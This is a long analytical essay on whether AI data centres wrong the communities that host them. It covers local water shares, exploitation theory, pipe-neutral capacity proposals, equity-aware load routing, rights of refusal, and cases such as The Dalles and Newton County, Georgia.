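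The details are less encouraging for a host community than the totals. Direct employment grew by only 300 jobs between 2023 and 2024. Nearly four fifths of the growth in supported jobs came from capital spending, such as construction, which a town cannot count on once its data centre is finished. The jobs are also scattered. PwC attributes 400,000 to Florida and only half as many to Virginia, although Virginia is the world's largest data-centre market.

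Some of the industry's allies make a more conditional claim. Castro (2026), in *What Communities Stand to Lose by Blocking Data Centers*, argues that hosting can bring tax revenue, jobs, better infrastructure and lower utility costs if communities adopt policies that capture the benefits. That condition matters because states lose between 52 and 91 cents of every dollar of tax breaks they give data centres, according to Tech Policy Press' *Community Benefits From a Hyperscale Data Center Are a Mighty Tall Order*. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that the necessary technology exists but that coordination, specific regulation and standard measures are missing. Masley is less worried about this because he thinks officials in dry places have already thought hard about managing water.

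### What a small national share can show

The national figure of 0.2 per cent does not show whether data centres wrong particular communities. Masley also examines individual places in making his case, but people often cite the figure without that local evidence.

The inference fails because a national share is an average. If a country had 1,000 towns that all consumed the same amount of water, and data centres took 40 per cent of the water in five of them and none anywhere else, their national share would be 0.2 per cent.

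In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres consumed about 550 million gallons of water in 2025, nearly 40 per cent of the city's total, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* (2026). That is 1.5 million gallons a day, or roughly a thousandth of one per cent of national consumption. American data centres consumed 50 million gallons a day on site in 2023, which would be enough for 33 cities in the same position. The national figure limits how many such places there can be and rules out data centres as a major cause of national water shortage, but it does not rule out a shortage in a particular town. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026), in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, likewise find that data centres use a small proportion of national water but can matter a great deal locally.

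A data centre's large share of local water use does not prove that it harms residents. Masley finds no damage to residents' water access in The Dalles, where Google's fees pay for essential improvements to the water system. He thinks data centres helped to raise household water bills in only one place, Newton County, Georgia, where Meta uses only about 2 per cent of the water. Meta's second campus was one of several reasons why the county needed a new treatment plant sooner. The effect on residents depends on how much spare capacity the system has and who pays to expand it. Critics add that a utility must build for demand on the hottest day, not the average one.

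Even a data centre's share of local water use can look more or less alarming depending on what counts as local. Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* originally reported that a planned data centre in Chile would use a thousand times as much water as a city of 88,000 people. Bateman and Masley discuss how Masley traced this figure to a confusion of litres with cubic metres, which led to a published correction. By Masley's calculation, the site's maximum permitted use was still 73 per cent of the city's total, but only about 10 per cent of the total for the municipal system that supplies the city.

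Figures for AI's share of water use also leave out procedural justice. In The Dalles, part of the dispute is about transparency, since reports on Google's water use have only recently become public. Whatever the size of a withdrawal, officials can treat residents fairly in approving it or wrong them by keeping it secret. Similarly, the landfill in Warren County covered a negligible fraction of the United States, but that would not have answered residents' objections.

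### If both sides gain, who is wronged?

A defender has a good argument even without the national average. Suppose a town knows how much water a data centre will use, but wants the tax revenue more and agrees to host it, and the company gains as well. Masley calls such agreements "positive-sum trades for everyone involved" and objects when critics describe them as buying off the locals. If the people who bear the burden have freely accepted it for something they value more, an outsider who calls the deal unjust seems to be overruling them.

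The starkest version of this reasoning is a World Bank memo from December 1991, signed by Lawrence Summers, then the bank's chief economist. In the memo, published as *The Lawrence Summers Memo* (Summers, 1991), he asks whether the bank should encourage dirty industries to move to poor countries. His main argument for doing so is that economists measure the cost of unhealthy pollution by the earnings people lose when they get sick or die, so the cost is lowest where wages are lowest.

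Suppose a load of waste will make 100 people too ill to work for a year. The lost earnings would be $5 million in a rich country where the annual wage is $50,000, but only $100,000 in a poor country where it is $1,000. If the rich country pays the poor one $1 million to take the waste, both gain when harm is measured by lost earnings, although the same number of people fall ill.

Summers also argues that the first units of pollution probably do little harm, so countries with clean air can absorb more with little damage, and he calls thinly populated African countries "vastly UNDER-polluted". Finally, he argues that demand for a clean environment rises with income. For example, people worry less about a tiny risk of prostate cancer in a country where many children die before age five.

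Mokhiber and Weissman report that the memo leaked and caused outrage, and that Summers apologised. Harvard Magazine's *Toxic Memo* (2001) describes it as only "purporting" to advocate these things. Whatever its purpose, the argument has two serious weaknesses. Measuring harm by lost earnings makes a person's illness count for less because they are poor. And the total cost is just as low if the rich country dumps the waste and pays nothing, so the memo's main argument holds even if the poor country gains nothing.

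Defenders of data centres don't have to accept any of this, because a data centre is not a toxic dump and their argument requires that the host actually receive the money. But Summers also regrets in the memo that so much pollution comes from industries such as electricity generation, which cannot easily move abroad. Data centres partly remove that obstacle, because a company can do its computing, and burn the fuel for it, far from its customers.

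Summers ends by listing his critics' likely objections, including moral reasons and intrinsic rights, and says that people could use them against every proposal the bank makes for freer trade. Critics therefore need to explain why some trades between rich and poor are unfair without condemning all of them.

### Deals that benefit both sides and still exploit one

Philosophers who study exploitation offer such an explanation. To exploit people is to take unfair advantage of them, and most philosophers think people can be exploited even when they end up better off, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001). In an example the entry borrows from John Locke, a seller charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sells for £100. The captain agrees and is better off, since the ship is worth more than he paid. He still has a complaint,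 because the seller used his desperation to set the price.

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer developed a general test from this kind of case. As Kuyumcuoğlu explains it in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, a deal is unfair if it divides the gains differently than a hypothetical competitive market would.

If hosting a data centre costs a town $2 million a year in water, noise and repairs, and the site is worth $20 million a year to the developer, any annual payment between those figures benefits both sides. If the developer pays $3 million, the town gains $1 million and the developer gains $17 million. But if competing developers would have bid the price up to $10 million, this developer has exploited the town by Wertheimer's test, even though the town is better off.

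Deals that critics find unjust can also pass the test. If hundreds of poor towns have equally good sites and would each accept $2.5 million, the competitive price is low, so a $3 million deal passes. Kuyumcuoğlu notes that Wertheimer considers only the terms of the deal, not how well off each side is otherwise, and that the philosopher Ruth Sample finds the test too conservative. Critics of extractivism would agree with her, because their complaint is largely about why the towns are poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this structural exploitation, in which the rules of the system, rather than a particular bargain, unfairly favour one side.

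Defenders reply that blocking an unfair deal can hurt the people it is meant to protect. If the state forbids the $3 million deal and the developer leaves, the town loses its $1 million gain. Defenders also find it odd to condemn a developer who brings a poor town a small benefit while excusing everyone who never offered it anything.

This is a strong reason not to ban such deals, but it does not make the terms fair. A developer who stands to gain $17 million could pay the town $10 million and still make a large profit. Residents may therefore do better by holding out, as the opponents in Cerrillos did, although they risk losing the project. A town's chance of getting more depends heavily on how many other towns would settle for less.

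## Two calls for change: fairer terms, or a right to refuse

People who agree that AI places unfair burdens on some communities can still disagree about the remedy. Reformers want companies and governments to measure the burdens, spread them more evenly and pay for them. Others put self-determination first and argue that a community should be able to refuse a project even when the terms are good. Reformers are mostly concerned with distributive justice, while advocates of refusal start from procedural justice and recognition.

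### The UN University's six principles

Aczel and colleagues propose six principles for AI. Transparency means that companies publish their energy use and the resulting carbon, water and land footprints in a standard form. Efficiency by design means building systems that need less energy. Equity and justice mean that people with scarce resources, or with a power grid that emits a lot of carbon or uses a lot of water or land, do not carry a disproportionate burden. Lifecycle responsibility extends from mining to disposal, and global cooperation means shared methods and safeguards. Sustainable use means that people choose a smaller model, or an ordinary web search, when that is enough.

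The researchers want disclosure rules to cover carbon, water and land together, because an operator that counts only carbon can improve its record by using more of someone else's water and land. For example, it could buy electricity made from bioenergy instead of coal. In UNRIC's press release, Aczel warns that judging AI by carbon alone creates new problems, "often in places that didn't ask for it".

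The principles include no rule for cases where the three footprints conflict. The researchers want governments to steer data centres away from places with scarce water or high-carbon electricity. Brazil's grid has a low carbon footprint but a high water footprint, so someone has to decide how much water use is acceptable to avoid a tonne of carbon. Greater efficiency makes computing cheaper, which encourages people to use more of it, so the researchers also recommend budgets that cap how much energy or computing an organisation uses.

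They recommend involving host communities early in siting decisions, giving them clear information and reinvesting locally. The press release adds "enforceable transparency and grievance mechanisms". None of the six principles mentions consent, so a community could get everything the principles call for and still have to accept the data centre.

### Paying for the pipes

Han, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more specific proposal in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, a study of public water systems in the United States. A utility has to build enough capacity for the day of highest demand. Data centres are hard to supply because many need most of their water in hot weather. Their peaking factor, the highest daily demand divided by the average, often reaches 6 and sometimes exceeds 10.

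Many technology companies have promised to be "water positive", which means returning more water than they consume. They measure this by volume over a whole year, but restoring a wetland in one valley doesn't help a treatment works in another that can't keep up in August.

Han and colleagues suggest that data centres should be "pipe neutral" instead, adding as much capacity to the public system as they take from it. They measure this with a Water Capacity Impact score:

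score = (capacity added − capacity allocated) ÷ capacity available

Suppose a town can spare 2 million gallons a day and allocates 1.5 million to a data centre. If the company adds no capacity, the score is (0 − 1.5) ÷ 2 = −0.75, so the data centre has taken three quarters of the capacity the town had left for growth. If the company adds 1.5 million gallons of capacity, the score is 0 and the project is pipe neutral. A score below −1 means the town doesn't have enough spare capacity to serve the data centre.

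New capacity costs roughly $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day, so pipe neutrality in this example would cost the company between $15 million and $60 million. A large technology company can absorb that much more easily than a small town can. Han and colleagues point to Amazon's commitment of up to $400 million for water infrastructure near its new data centres in Louisiana as a model. At those prices, the full $400 million would buy at least 10 million gallons a day of capacity, more than the roughly 8 million needed by the planned sites elsewhere with the highest demand.

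They do not want data centres to give up water altogether. Evaporative cooling can cut a site's peak electricity demand by 10 to 35 per cent compared with dry cooling, which helps the grid on the same hot days when the water system is under strain.

The proposal's main weakness is that paying for a bigger treatment works doesn't add water to the river. In Virginia, one data centre's allocation may grow from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day. According to county records, this would limit supply for other places that depend on the same water authority, which would need a new source. Finding one and bringing it into service can take 20 years or more.

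### Sending the computing somewhere else

A company with data centres in several regions can also choose where to do its computing. Software already routes users' requests between sites, often to the nearest one or to wherever electricity is cheap. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI via Geographical Load Balancing*, designed a routing method that also limits the burden on the worst-off site. In slightly simplified notation, it chooses the routing that minimises:

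G + a · maxᵢ Hᵢ(Wᵢ) + b · maxᵢ Kᵢ(Cᵢ)

G is the total cost of electricity across all sites. Wᵢ and Cᵢ are the average water and carbon footprints of site i over the whole period. The functions Hᵢ and Kᵢ convert those footprints into a measure of local harm, so a litre of water can count for more in a dry place. "Max" selects the site where the harm is greatest, and the weights a and b set how much that harm counts relative to the electricity cost. Every request must be sent to a site, and no site can take more than its servers can handle.

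This is a form of minimax fairness, which means making the largest burden as small as possible. Li and colleagues chose it over strict equality because a company could equalise its footprints by making the cleaner sites dirtier.

A site's water footprint includes both direct and indirect use:

W = (d + q × p) × e

Here d is the water evaporated on site per kilowatt-hour of computing, q is the water used to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity, p is the site's total electricity use divided by its computing electricity, and e is the computing energy.

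For example, a company might have 10,000 kilowatt-hours of computing to do and two sites, one dry and one cool. At the dry site, d is 3.8 litres, q is 2 and p is 1.1, so each kilowatt-hour of computing uses 3.8 + 2 × 1.1 = 6 litres. At the cool site, it uses 0.9 + 1 × 1.1 = 2 litres. Each kilowatt-hour costs 5 cents at the dry site and 8 cents at the cool one. The example leaves out carbon, counts every litre equally, and sets a at 1 cent per litre.

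| Share of computing at the dry site | Electricity cost | Water, dry site (litres) | Water, cool site (litres) | Cost plus 1 cent per litre at the worst-off site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | $500 | 60,000 | 0 | $1,100 |
| None | $800 | 0 | 20,000 | $1,000 |
| One quarter | $725 | 15,000 | 15,000 | $875 |

The third option is the best possible. Moving one more kilowatt-hour to the dry site saves 3 cents on electricity but adds 6 cents' worth of water to the larger burden. Moving one to the cool site costs 3 cents more for electricity and adds 2 cents' worth of water there.

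But the "fair" answer uses 30,000 litres in all, half of them from the dry site. That is 10,000 more than the cool site would need to do all the computing. The total is higher because the example counts a litre at the dry site the same as a litre at the cool one. If a litre at the dry site counts three times as much, the best split sends only a tenth of the computing there, and the dry site uses 6,000 litres and the cool one 18,000. The choice of H therefore matters as much as the principle of protecting the worst-off.

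A real operator also can't know in advance which site will end the month worst off. The algorithm therefore puts an internal price on water and carbon at each site. It sends requests wherever the electricity cost plus these prices is lowest, then raises the price at any site running above its target and lowers it at any site running below.

Li and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated data centres in the United States, Europe and Asia. They used 18 days of power readings from servers running BLOOM, an open language model released in 2022, and scaled them up. The results, per site, were:

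| Routing rule | Average electricity cost | Average water (thousand litres) | Water at the worst-off site (thousand litres) | Carbon at the worst-off site (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest electricity | $29,170 | 1,525 | 2,608 | 205 |
| Least total water | $56,184 | 1,244 | 2,010 | 224 |
| Nearest site | $47,038 | 1,447 | 2,091 | 143 |
| Equity-aware | $37,643 | 1,449 | 1,928 | 139 |
| Equity-aware, knowing the future | $36,106 | 1,432 | 1,705 | 129 |

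Compared with seeking cheap electricity, the equity-aware rule cut water use at the worst-off site by 26 per cent and raised the electricity bill by 29 per cent. Compared with using the nearest site, it cut that water use by only 8 per cent, but the electricity cost 20 per cent less. Compared with minimising total water use, it cut water use at the worst-off site by only 4 per cent and used 16 per cent more water overall, but it cost a third less and also kept carbon down.

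The simulation counted every litre equally, as the first version of the two-site example does, so its worst-off site was the one with the largest footprint, which isn't necessarily where people are short of water. Much of the later work tries to fix this. Talukder, Bin Rahim and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Bits and Drops*, weight each litre by how scarce water is in the county and month in which it is used, and trace electricity back to the power plants that supply it. They find that routing by scarcity could cut this weighted water use by up to 25 per cent in the United States, an upper bound that assumes perfect planning. They also find that minimising unweighted litres can make matters worse, by moving demand to power plants in drier places.

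*Green-LLM* (2025) compared routing work to the nearest data centre with a method that keeps total water use within a budget. Total water use was almost the same, but nearest-site routing used 6.6 times as much water at a data centre in Los Angeles, where water is scarce. The other method moved some of the work to places such as Texas and Oregon, which the study treats as less stressed. But a less stressed region can still contain a town like The Dalles, Oregon, where one company already takes a large share of the water.

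The choice of weights can also account for most of the result. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) reports that the weighted water footprint of a single AI request is about twelve times as large at Huawei's Horinger campus in China as at a campus in Nusajaya, Malaysia. Nearly all of that difference comes from the regional water ratings used as weights, which are 11 for Horinger and 1 for Nusajaya.

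Hajiesmaili, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Environmentally Equitable AI*, simplify the objective to total cost plus the largest regional burden multiplied by a weight. They suggest that companies could also move model training between regions, because it can be paused and resumed and is less tied to a place than answering users' requests.

Even with good weights, routing has two limits as a remedy. It works on averages over weeks or months, so a site with a modest average footprint can still overwhelm a town's water system on the hottest day. The operator also sets a and b, so it decides how much a town's water is worth against its own electricity bill.

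### The case for refusal

The Climate Justice Alliance, an American coalition of community groups, wants residents to have that power instead. Its fact sheet, *Data Centers and AI Infrastructure*, says communities have a right to full information about a project and to "shape, influence, or decline" it. They should be able to decide that a project does not serve the public interest.

The argument for a right to refuse doesn't depend on how much water a data centre uses. If residents can discuss the colour of the fence and the size of the payment but can't stop the project, they have a say only in its terms. A good offer also doesn't settle who has the right to accept it. Mervin Raudabaugh, the Pennsylvania farmer who turned down a developer, didn't have to prove that a data centre would harm him. Advocates of refusal want similar protection for people who have a stake in a place but don't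 own the land.

But Raudabaugh bore most of the cost of his own refusal, while a town that refuses also does so on behalf of residents who wanted the jobs or the lower taxes. A right to refuse without proving harm would also let a rich suburb keep out cheap housing or wind turbines.

The alliance's factual claims are less careful than its argument about rights. The fact sheet says that water evaporated in cooling is "lost forever", but it falls again as rain, though often somewhere else. Its complaint about secrecy is stronger, because local officials often sign non-disclosure agreements with developers, and residents can't give informed consent to a project whose details they aren't allowed to see.

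Amy Margolies, of a community group in West Virginia, describes the same problem in the National Wildlife Federation's *The AI Data Center Boom Is an Environmental Justice Crisis*. She recalls that residents learned of plans for a 1,600-megawatt gas plant to power a data-centre complex when someone saw a permit notice in the local paper. Even the county commission did not know what it was, she says. Campaigners elsewhere have turned to moratoriums to gain time.

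Civil rights groups also say that data centres, like highways and refineries before them, are being built where land is cheap and political resistance is weak, according to Axios' *AI boom fuels "environmental justice" fears in communities of color*. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, has challenged Elon Musk's company xAI over gas generators at its data centre in a historically Black part of Memphis, saying they violate the Clean Air Act. An xAI representative said that newer equipment would make the site "the lowest-emitting facility in the country".

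In its Memphis challenge, the NAACP asks for enforcement of an existing pollution law, a narrower demand than a right to refuse. If the generators met the legal limits, this argument would fail, but residents who believe that nobody asked them could still object on that ground.

LaTricea Adams, who runs a community organisation in Memphis, told Axios that data centres are "predatory" because they "target cities desperate for economic development". This is a problem for both calls for change, because a desperate city will accept poor compensation and will find it hard to use a right to refuse.

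### Consent in international law

Indigenous peoples have the firmest legal basis for a right to refuse. Under the principle of free, prior and informed consent, they may give or withhold agreement before a project affects their land. Consent is "free" if it is given without threats or bribes, "prior" if it is given before the government approves the project, and "informed" if people understand the project's likely effects.

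The main text is the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, adopted by the General Assembly in 2007. Under Article 32, states are to consult Indigenous peoples, through their own representative institutions, "in order to obtain" their consent before approving projects that affect their land. The article specifically mentions minerals and water. Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. On the weaker reading, a government that consults in good faith and fails to get agreement has still complied with the article. The declaration is stricter about moving people off their land and storing hazardous materials there, both of which require consent.

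Unlike the declaration, the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, from 1989, is a treaty, but only about two dozen states have ratified it. Chile, Argentina and Mexico have, and the United States has not. For most projects, it requires governments to consult with the aim of reaching agreement, but not to reach it. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in 2007, in a case brought by the Saramaka, a tribal people in Suriname, when it ruled that the state needed their consent for large projects with a major impact on their territory.

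The Climate Justice Alliance says data-centre projects in the United States go ahead without tribal nations' consent and put burial grounds and sacred sites at risk. Axios reports a similar complaint from Indigenous nations in the West. Neither identifies a particular project, so these claims warrant investigation but don't prove a violation.

None of these texts gives an ordinary town the same right. Indigenous peoples have a special claim because they governed their land before the present state did, and many never agreed to give it up. A suburb of Phoenix has no such claim against Arizona. Its power to refuse comes from planning law, which a state legislature can change. The case for extending the right to refuse to every community therefore has to rest on local democracy. But democracies routinely let a larger public overrule a smaller one, as when a government builds a railway.

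### Can money replace water or land?

Whether people need fairer terms or a right to refuse depends on what they lose. If a data centre uses up a town's spare pumping capacity, the company can pay for more pumps. If it dries up a household's well, the company may be able to connect the house to the mains. Reformers usually have losses like these in mind, and payment can fully remedy them.

Other losses are harder to compensate for. Money can't quickly provide another river for the Virginia towns that share a water authority. If the Lickan Antay researcher in the Atacama is right that an aquifer could take a century to recover, the people who negotiate a payment for it may all be dead by then. Money also can't replace water that people hold sacred, as the Lickan Antay do.

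A reformer can reply that people do sometimes sell things they hold dear, and that outsiders shouldn't forbid it. This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it also supports a right to refuse, because it means the people affected should decide. That right also helps test the price, since a payment is more likely to be enough if residents could walk away and don't. Officials who set compensation by formula can't check it this way.

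The test is imperfect. One community on the route of a pipeline could hold out for nearly all of the project's profit, and a majority could sell water that a minority depends on. Promises can also be broken after a community consents, as Valdivia says the government did in Maconí. The community needed a contract it could enforce as well as the right to refuse.

### Does a refusal move the harm?

The most serious objection to local vetoes is that a developer turned away by one town may go to a poorer or less organised one. In the two-site example, which shows when this matters, a veto amounts to a rule that one site gets none of the computing.

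If the dry town refuses, the cool town's water use rises from 15,000 litres to 20,000, but total use falls from 30,000 to 20,000. If the cool town refuses, the dry town's use rises from 15,000 litres to 60,000. The right to refuse can therefore help or do great damage, depending on which town uses it. Reformers can fairly say that a planner looking at both towns would foresee this, while each town votes only on its own project. If the cool town is also richer, with lawyers and time to attend hearings, the worse outcome is the more likely one.

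Advocates of refusal reply that the dry town should have the right too. If both refuse, the company has to improve its offer, change the design or do without the extra computing. There is some evidence that designs can change. Google switched to waterless cooling at Cerrillos after residents objected. Near Tucson, Arizona, where activists oppose a data centre called Project Blue, the developer now says its air-cooled design will need no more drinking water than an ordinary office.

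But a town that badly needs the money is less able to refuse a project, even if it has an equal right to do so. Both camps therefore need a way to help the weakest places bargain or do without the project, which neither a routing algorithm nor a veto provides. The UN University's researchers come closest to proposing one when they ask international institutions to reduce the incentives for shifting burdens across borders, though they don't say how.

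Totals for cancelled projects don't show how often vetoes move the harm to another place. The National Wildlife Federation cites a 2025 estimate that local opposition had blocked or delayed $64 billion of data-centre projects, but that figure doesn't show how many were later built in another county, or who lived there.

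## Does data centre water use harm the places that supply it?

Critics and defenders of data centres mostly agree on how much water the centres use each year. Masley gives a figure of 50 million gallons a day for on-site consumption in the United States in 2023, or about 18 billion gallons a year. The Water Foundation, which wants communities to be able to block data centres, puts annual use at 17 to 19 billion gallons. Gioino (2026), in *America's data centers are thirsty. Rural towns are paying the price*, gives 17.4 billion for 2023 and attributes the figure to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

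People disagree about what to compare data centres' water use with. The fifty million gallons they consume each day is 0.04 per cent of all the fresh water Americans consume, most of which goes to farming. But data centres get 97 per cent of their water from municipal systems, which also supply people's homes. Customers of public water systems consume about 4.2 billion gallons a day, and data centres account for 1.2 per cent of that, a share about thirty times as large as their share of all fresh water. Comparing data centres with golf courses has a similar problem, because drinking water makes up about a tenth or less of the water golf courses use.

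Masley replies that drinking water isn't a separate scarce resource, because treating 1,000 gallons of fresh water costs only about a dollar. If a place has plenty of river water but a small treatment plant, he expects a big new customer to pay for a larger one, which should make water cheaper for everyone. He has found hardly any American towns with plenty of untreated water where commercial demand has raised household prices. Whether he is right depends on how easily a utility can expand its pipes and treatment plants, and on who pays.

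### The hottest day of the year

Water utilities have to build for the day of highest demand, so Han and colleagues estimated how much water capacity American data centres will need on their peak days. They took water use from the 2024 sustainability reports of five giant technology companies and seven firms that rent out data-centre space. The technology companies account for about 86 per cent of the computing load in their part of the industry, but the rental firms account for only 22 per cent of theirs. Companies rarely publish their peak use, so the researchers looked for it in utility data, planning documents and government records.

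Their calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the forecast computing energy by WUE, the litres consumed per kilowatt-hour, to get a year's consumption.
2. Divide by the share of withdrawn water that evaporates, which is about 75 per cent. For other customers of public systems it is about 12 per cent, because most of their water goes down the drain and back to a treatment works.
3. Divide by 365 to get the average daily withdrawal.
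4. Multiply by a peaking factor of 4.5 to get the capacity needed.

The ranges below run from slow to fast growth in computing:

| Million gallons a day, unless stated | 2024 | 2030, WUE unchanged | 2030, WUE falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average withdrawal | 68–79 | 223–402 | 118–214 |
| Capacity needed | 306–357 | 1,003–1,809 | 533–961 |
| New capacity since 2024 | – | 697–1,451 | 227–604 |
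| Value of the new capacity | – | $7–58 billion | $2–24 billion |

For comparison, New York City supplies about 1,000 million gallons on an average day. The totals are not a forecast of utilities' spending, since some of the capacity may already exist. The country's data centres also will not all reach their peaks on the same day.

The peaking factor is the least certain part of the calculation. The researchers estimate a factor of at least 2.2 for a Phoenix data centre that uses cooling towers all year, and about 6.5 for an Iowa site that evaporates water only in hot weather. Planned sites often have factors of 6 to 8, and in 2024 the data centres supplied by one utility in northern Virginia reached 10. Other customers usually have factors between 1.5 and 2.5. An average of 4.5 for data centres looks reasonable, but it is based on few sites.

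Han and colleagues also use a peaking factor of 4.5 in every scenario, which probably makes the optimistic scenario too optimistic. One of the main ways to save water over a year is to cool with air and evaporate water only on the hottest days. This cuts annual use much more than peak use, which raises the peaking factor.

An AI data centre in Wisconsin is an extreme case. It has requested 700,000 gallons a day of capacity but expects to use an average of only 23,000, because it will need cooling water for at most 480 hours a year. Its peaking factor is therefore:

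700,000 ÷ 23,000 ≈ 30

The site would use 8.4 million gallons of water a year, about as much as 76 American households. On its peak day, it could use half as much water as Masley's home town of 16,000 people in Massachusetts.

If the local utility charged only for the water it sold, at the typical commercial price Masley cites of $5.56 per 1,000 gallons, it would collect about $47,000 a year. Building the requested capacity would cost $7 million to $28 million, at $10 million to $40 million for each million gallons a day, so water sales would take at least 150 years to cover it. Masley's argument that big customers pay for better water systems therefore depends on the utility charging separately for capacity. Many utilities do, and state laws often require large users to pay a fair share. Another Wisconsin data centre's request for 1.2 million gallons a day reportedly led to more than $100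 million of upgrades, at the developer's expense.

A utility with enough spare capacity wouldn't have to build anything. But in the EPA's most recent national survey, from 2006, systems serving between 10,000 and 50,000 people averaged only 840,000 gallons a day of spare capacity. The Wisconsin site would take most of that amount.

The peaking factor shows only how far the annual figure understates what the utility must be able to deliver. A high factor is not a harm in itself. If the Wisconsin site used 700,000 gallons every day of the year, its peaking factor would be 1, but the utility would need the same pipes and the river would lose far more water.

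The burden also varies enormously between places. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, compared ten American sites by the share of the local utility's peak-day capacity that each would consume. The results ranged from 0.2 per cent to 134 per cent. (Shaolei Ren worked on both this study and Han's.)

A utility can't supply 134 per cent of its capacity, so a site like that needs new infrastructure or a different cooling system. West Des Moines Water Works announced in 2022 that it would not consider new data centres unless they could greatly reduce their peak water use. Many of the data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, use dry cooling. Han and colleagues think this is partly because the utility might not have had enough water for all of them on the hottest days. They object that people then count the unmet demand for water as zero,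 although dry cooling adds load to the power grid.

Masley could fairly answer that this is good planning. Han and colleagues have shown that data centres can take up a lot of scarce capacity, but not that households have gone short of water as a result.

### Newton County, Georgia

The best-known case of people losing their water is in Georgia. Beverly and Jeff Morris rely on a well and live about 1,000 feet from a data centre that Meta began building in 2018. Tan reports in *Their water taps ran dry when Meta built next door* that within months their washing machine and toilet had stopped working, and that some of the taps later ran dry. Jeff Morris traced the problem to sediment in the water. The couple have spent $5,000 on the problem and can't afford $25,000 for a new well.

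The Morrises and three other families are now suing Meta, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia families sue Meta, accuse its data center of tainting their water* (2026) reports. They allege that clearing trees, blasting and digging disturbed the aquifer and filled their wells with silt. Meta calls the suit baseless. It says the site gets all its water from the local utility, and that a study it commissioned found groundwater flows away from the families' land.

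The evidence on the cause is poor. The timing suggests that construction is the cause, and several neighbours have had similar trouble, but WSB-TV (2026) spoke to a nearby homeowner whose well water is fine. Meta paid for the only study so far. The company told Tan in 2025 that an effect on the groundwater supply was "unlikely", but by May 2026 it told Gioino that the study "confirmed there is no connection". The public agency that manages the industrial park did not study the wells before construction began, so there is no baseline for today's water. Neither the EPA nor the state regulates private wells, though the EPA has promised to look into the reports.

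Masley goes further than this evidence when he writes that Meta "clearly wronged" the residents and owes them compensation. But he blames the construction work, and argues that any large building could have done the same damage. If he is right, the case is not evidence about cooling water, since the trouble started before the data centre was running, but the damage would still be a harm of hosting one. Companies are building very large structures in rural areas where people depend on wells, and testing those wells before the blasting starts would make such disputes much easier to resolve.

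Sources disagree about how much of the public water supply Meta's data centre uses. The head of the county's water authority told Tan that it uses about 10 per cent of the county's daily total, while WSB-TV reports 102,000 gallons a day, or about 2 per cent. Tan's article says a data centre like Meta's uses around 500,000 gallons a day, so both percentages imply the same county total of about 5 million gallons.

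Newton County's water plan, *One Water Resources Analysis* (2024), gives a much larger total of 17 to 21 million gallons a day for 2025, including water sold to neighbouring counties. Two Meta campuses account for 2 to 3 per cent of that total, and a drug factory uses a similar amount. A planned Rivian car factory would eventually use 2 to 4 million gallons a day.

Tan reports that the county is on track for a water deficit by 2030. In the plan, this happens only in the high-demand case, which the planners call a worst case. In that case, average demand in 2030 would exceed the permitted supply by 0.6 million gallons a day if industry reuses as much water as it can, and by 1.9 million if it reuses none. In the low-demand case, which draws on recent meter readings, there is no deficit until 2045.

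The two Meta campuses would use 1 million gallons a day in the high case, so the smaller deficit would disappear without them. It would also disappear without either of two other developments on the planners' list. Blame is hard to assign because each new development uses only a few per cent of the water.

Other companies' planned data centres could matter more. Nine had applied by the time of Tan's article, and some wanted as much as 6 million gallons a day. "We just don't have the water," the head of the authority said. One local mayor expected water rates to rise by 33 per cent in two years, compared with a usual 2 per cent a year. Masley counts Meta's second campus among several causes of the increases, but points out that monthly water and sewer bills had risen only from about $73 in 2015 to $85 in 2025, more slowly than inflation. On this evidence, running the Meta data centre has slightly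 raised household bills but has not cut off anyone's water.

Construction also uses water. In Fayette County, also in Georgia, the developer QTS used more than 29 million gallons before the county discovered that it had not been billing the company properly, Gioino reports. Nearby residents had been complaining of low water pressure. QTS denies affecting the pressure, and the amount is less than half a per cent of what the county produces in a year. But the county had told QTS that its use was well above the approved peak, and a peak in use could lower pressure in one neighbourhood without noticeably changing the county's annual total.

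A contractor took about 650,000 gallons of city water, as much as six or seven households use in a year, to control dust at the Project Blue site outside Tucson. The city council had already voted to have nothing to do with the project. The developer says it had a permit, but the city says the paperwork covered only use inside the city's service area. The complaint is about procedural justice, since the city had refused to supply the project.

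### Are two thirds of new data centres in dry places?

The Water Foundation says that two thirds of new data-centre construction in the United States since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress. This widely repeated figure comes from a 2025 Bloomberg investigation. According to GIJN's *Techniques for Investigating Data Centers*, a guide for journalists, Bloomberg's data reporter took the locations of some 8,000 data centres from the research firm DC Byte and laid them over a World Resources Institute map of water stress. An algorithm then gave each site the highest stress score found within 30 miles of it.

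Water stress is the demand for water in a river basin relative to the renewable supply. S&P Global's *Beneath the surface* puts the threshold for high stress at 40 on a scale of 1 to 100, as the World Resources Institute does.

Taking the highest score within 30 miles pushes the result upwards. A circle that size covers about 2,800 square miles, and one dry basin at its edge is enough to mark a data centre as stressed. This may be why Bloomberg's map shows high stress in northern Virginia, which surprised Masley because the information he could find rated the region low to medium. It would be better to score the basin that supplies each site, however far away it is.

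The figure is also a count of buildings, so a data centre that evaporates no water adds as much to it as one that evaporates a million gallons a day. And we can't tell from it whether data centres are unusual in being built in these areas, because it doesn't cover new homes or factories.

The claim has also changed as others have repeated it. The World Resources Institute applies it to data centres "built or in development since 2022", but TechRepublic's *AI Data Centers Boom is Draining Water From Drought-Prone Areas* (2025) leaves out those in development. In an interview that Masley quotes, the journalist Karen Hao extended it to the whole world and described the places as having no access to fresh water. A place with high water stress, where many users compete for the supply, can still have running water, as Phoenix does.

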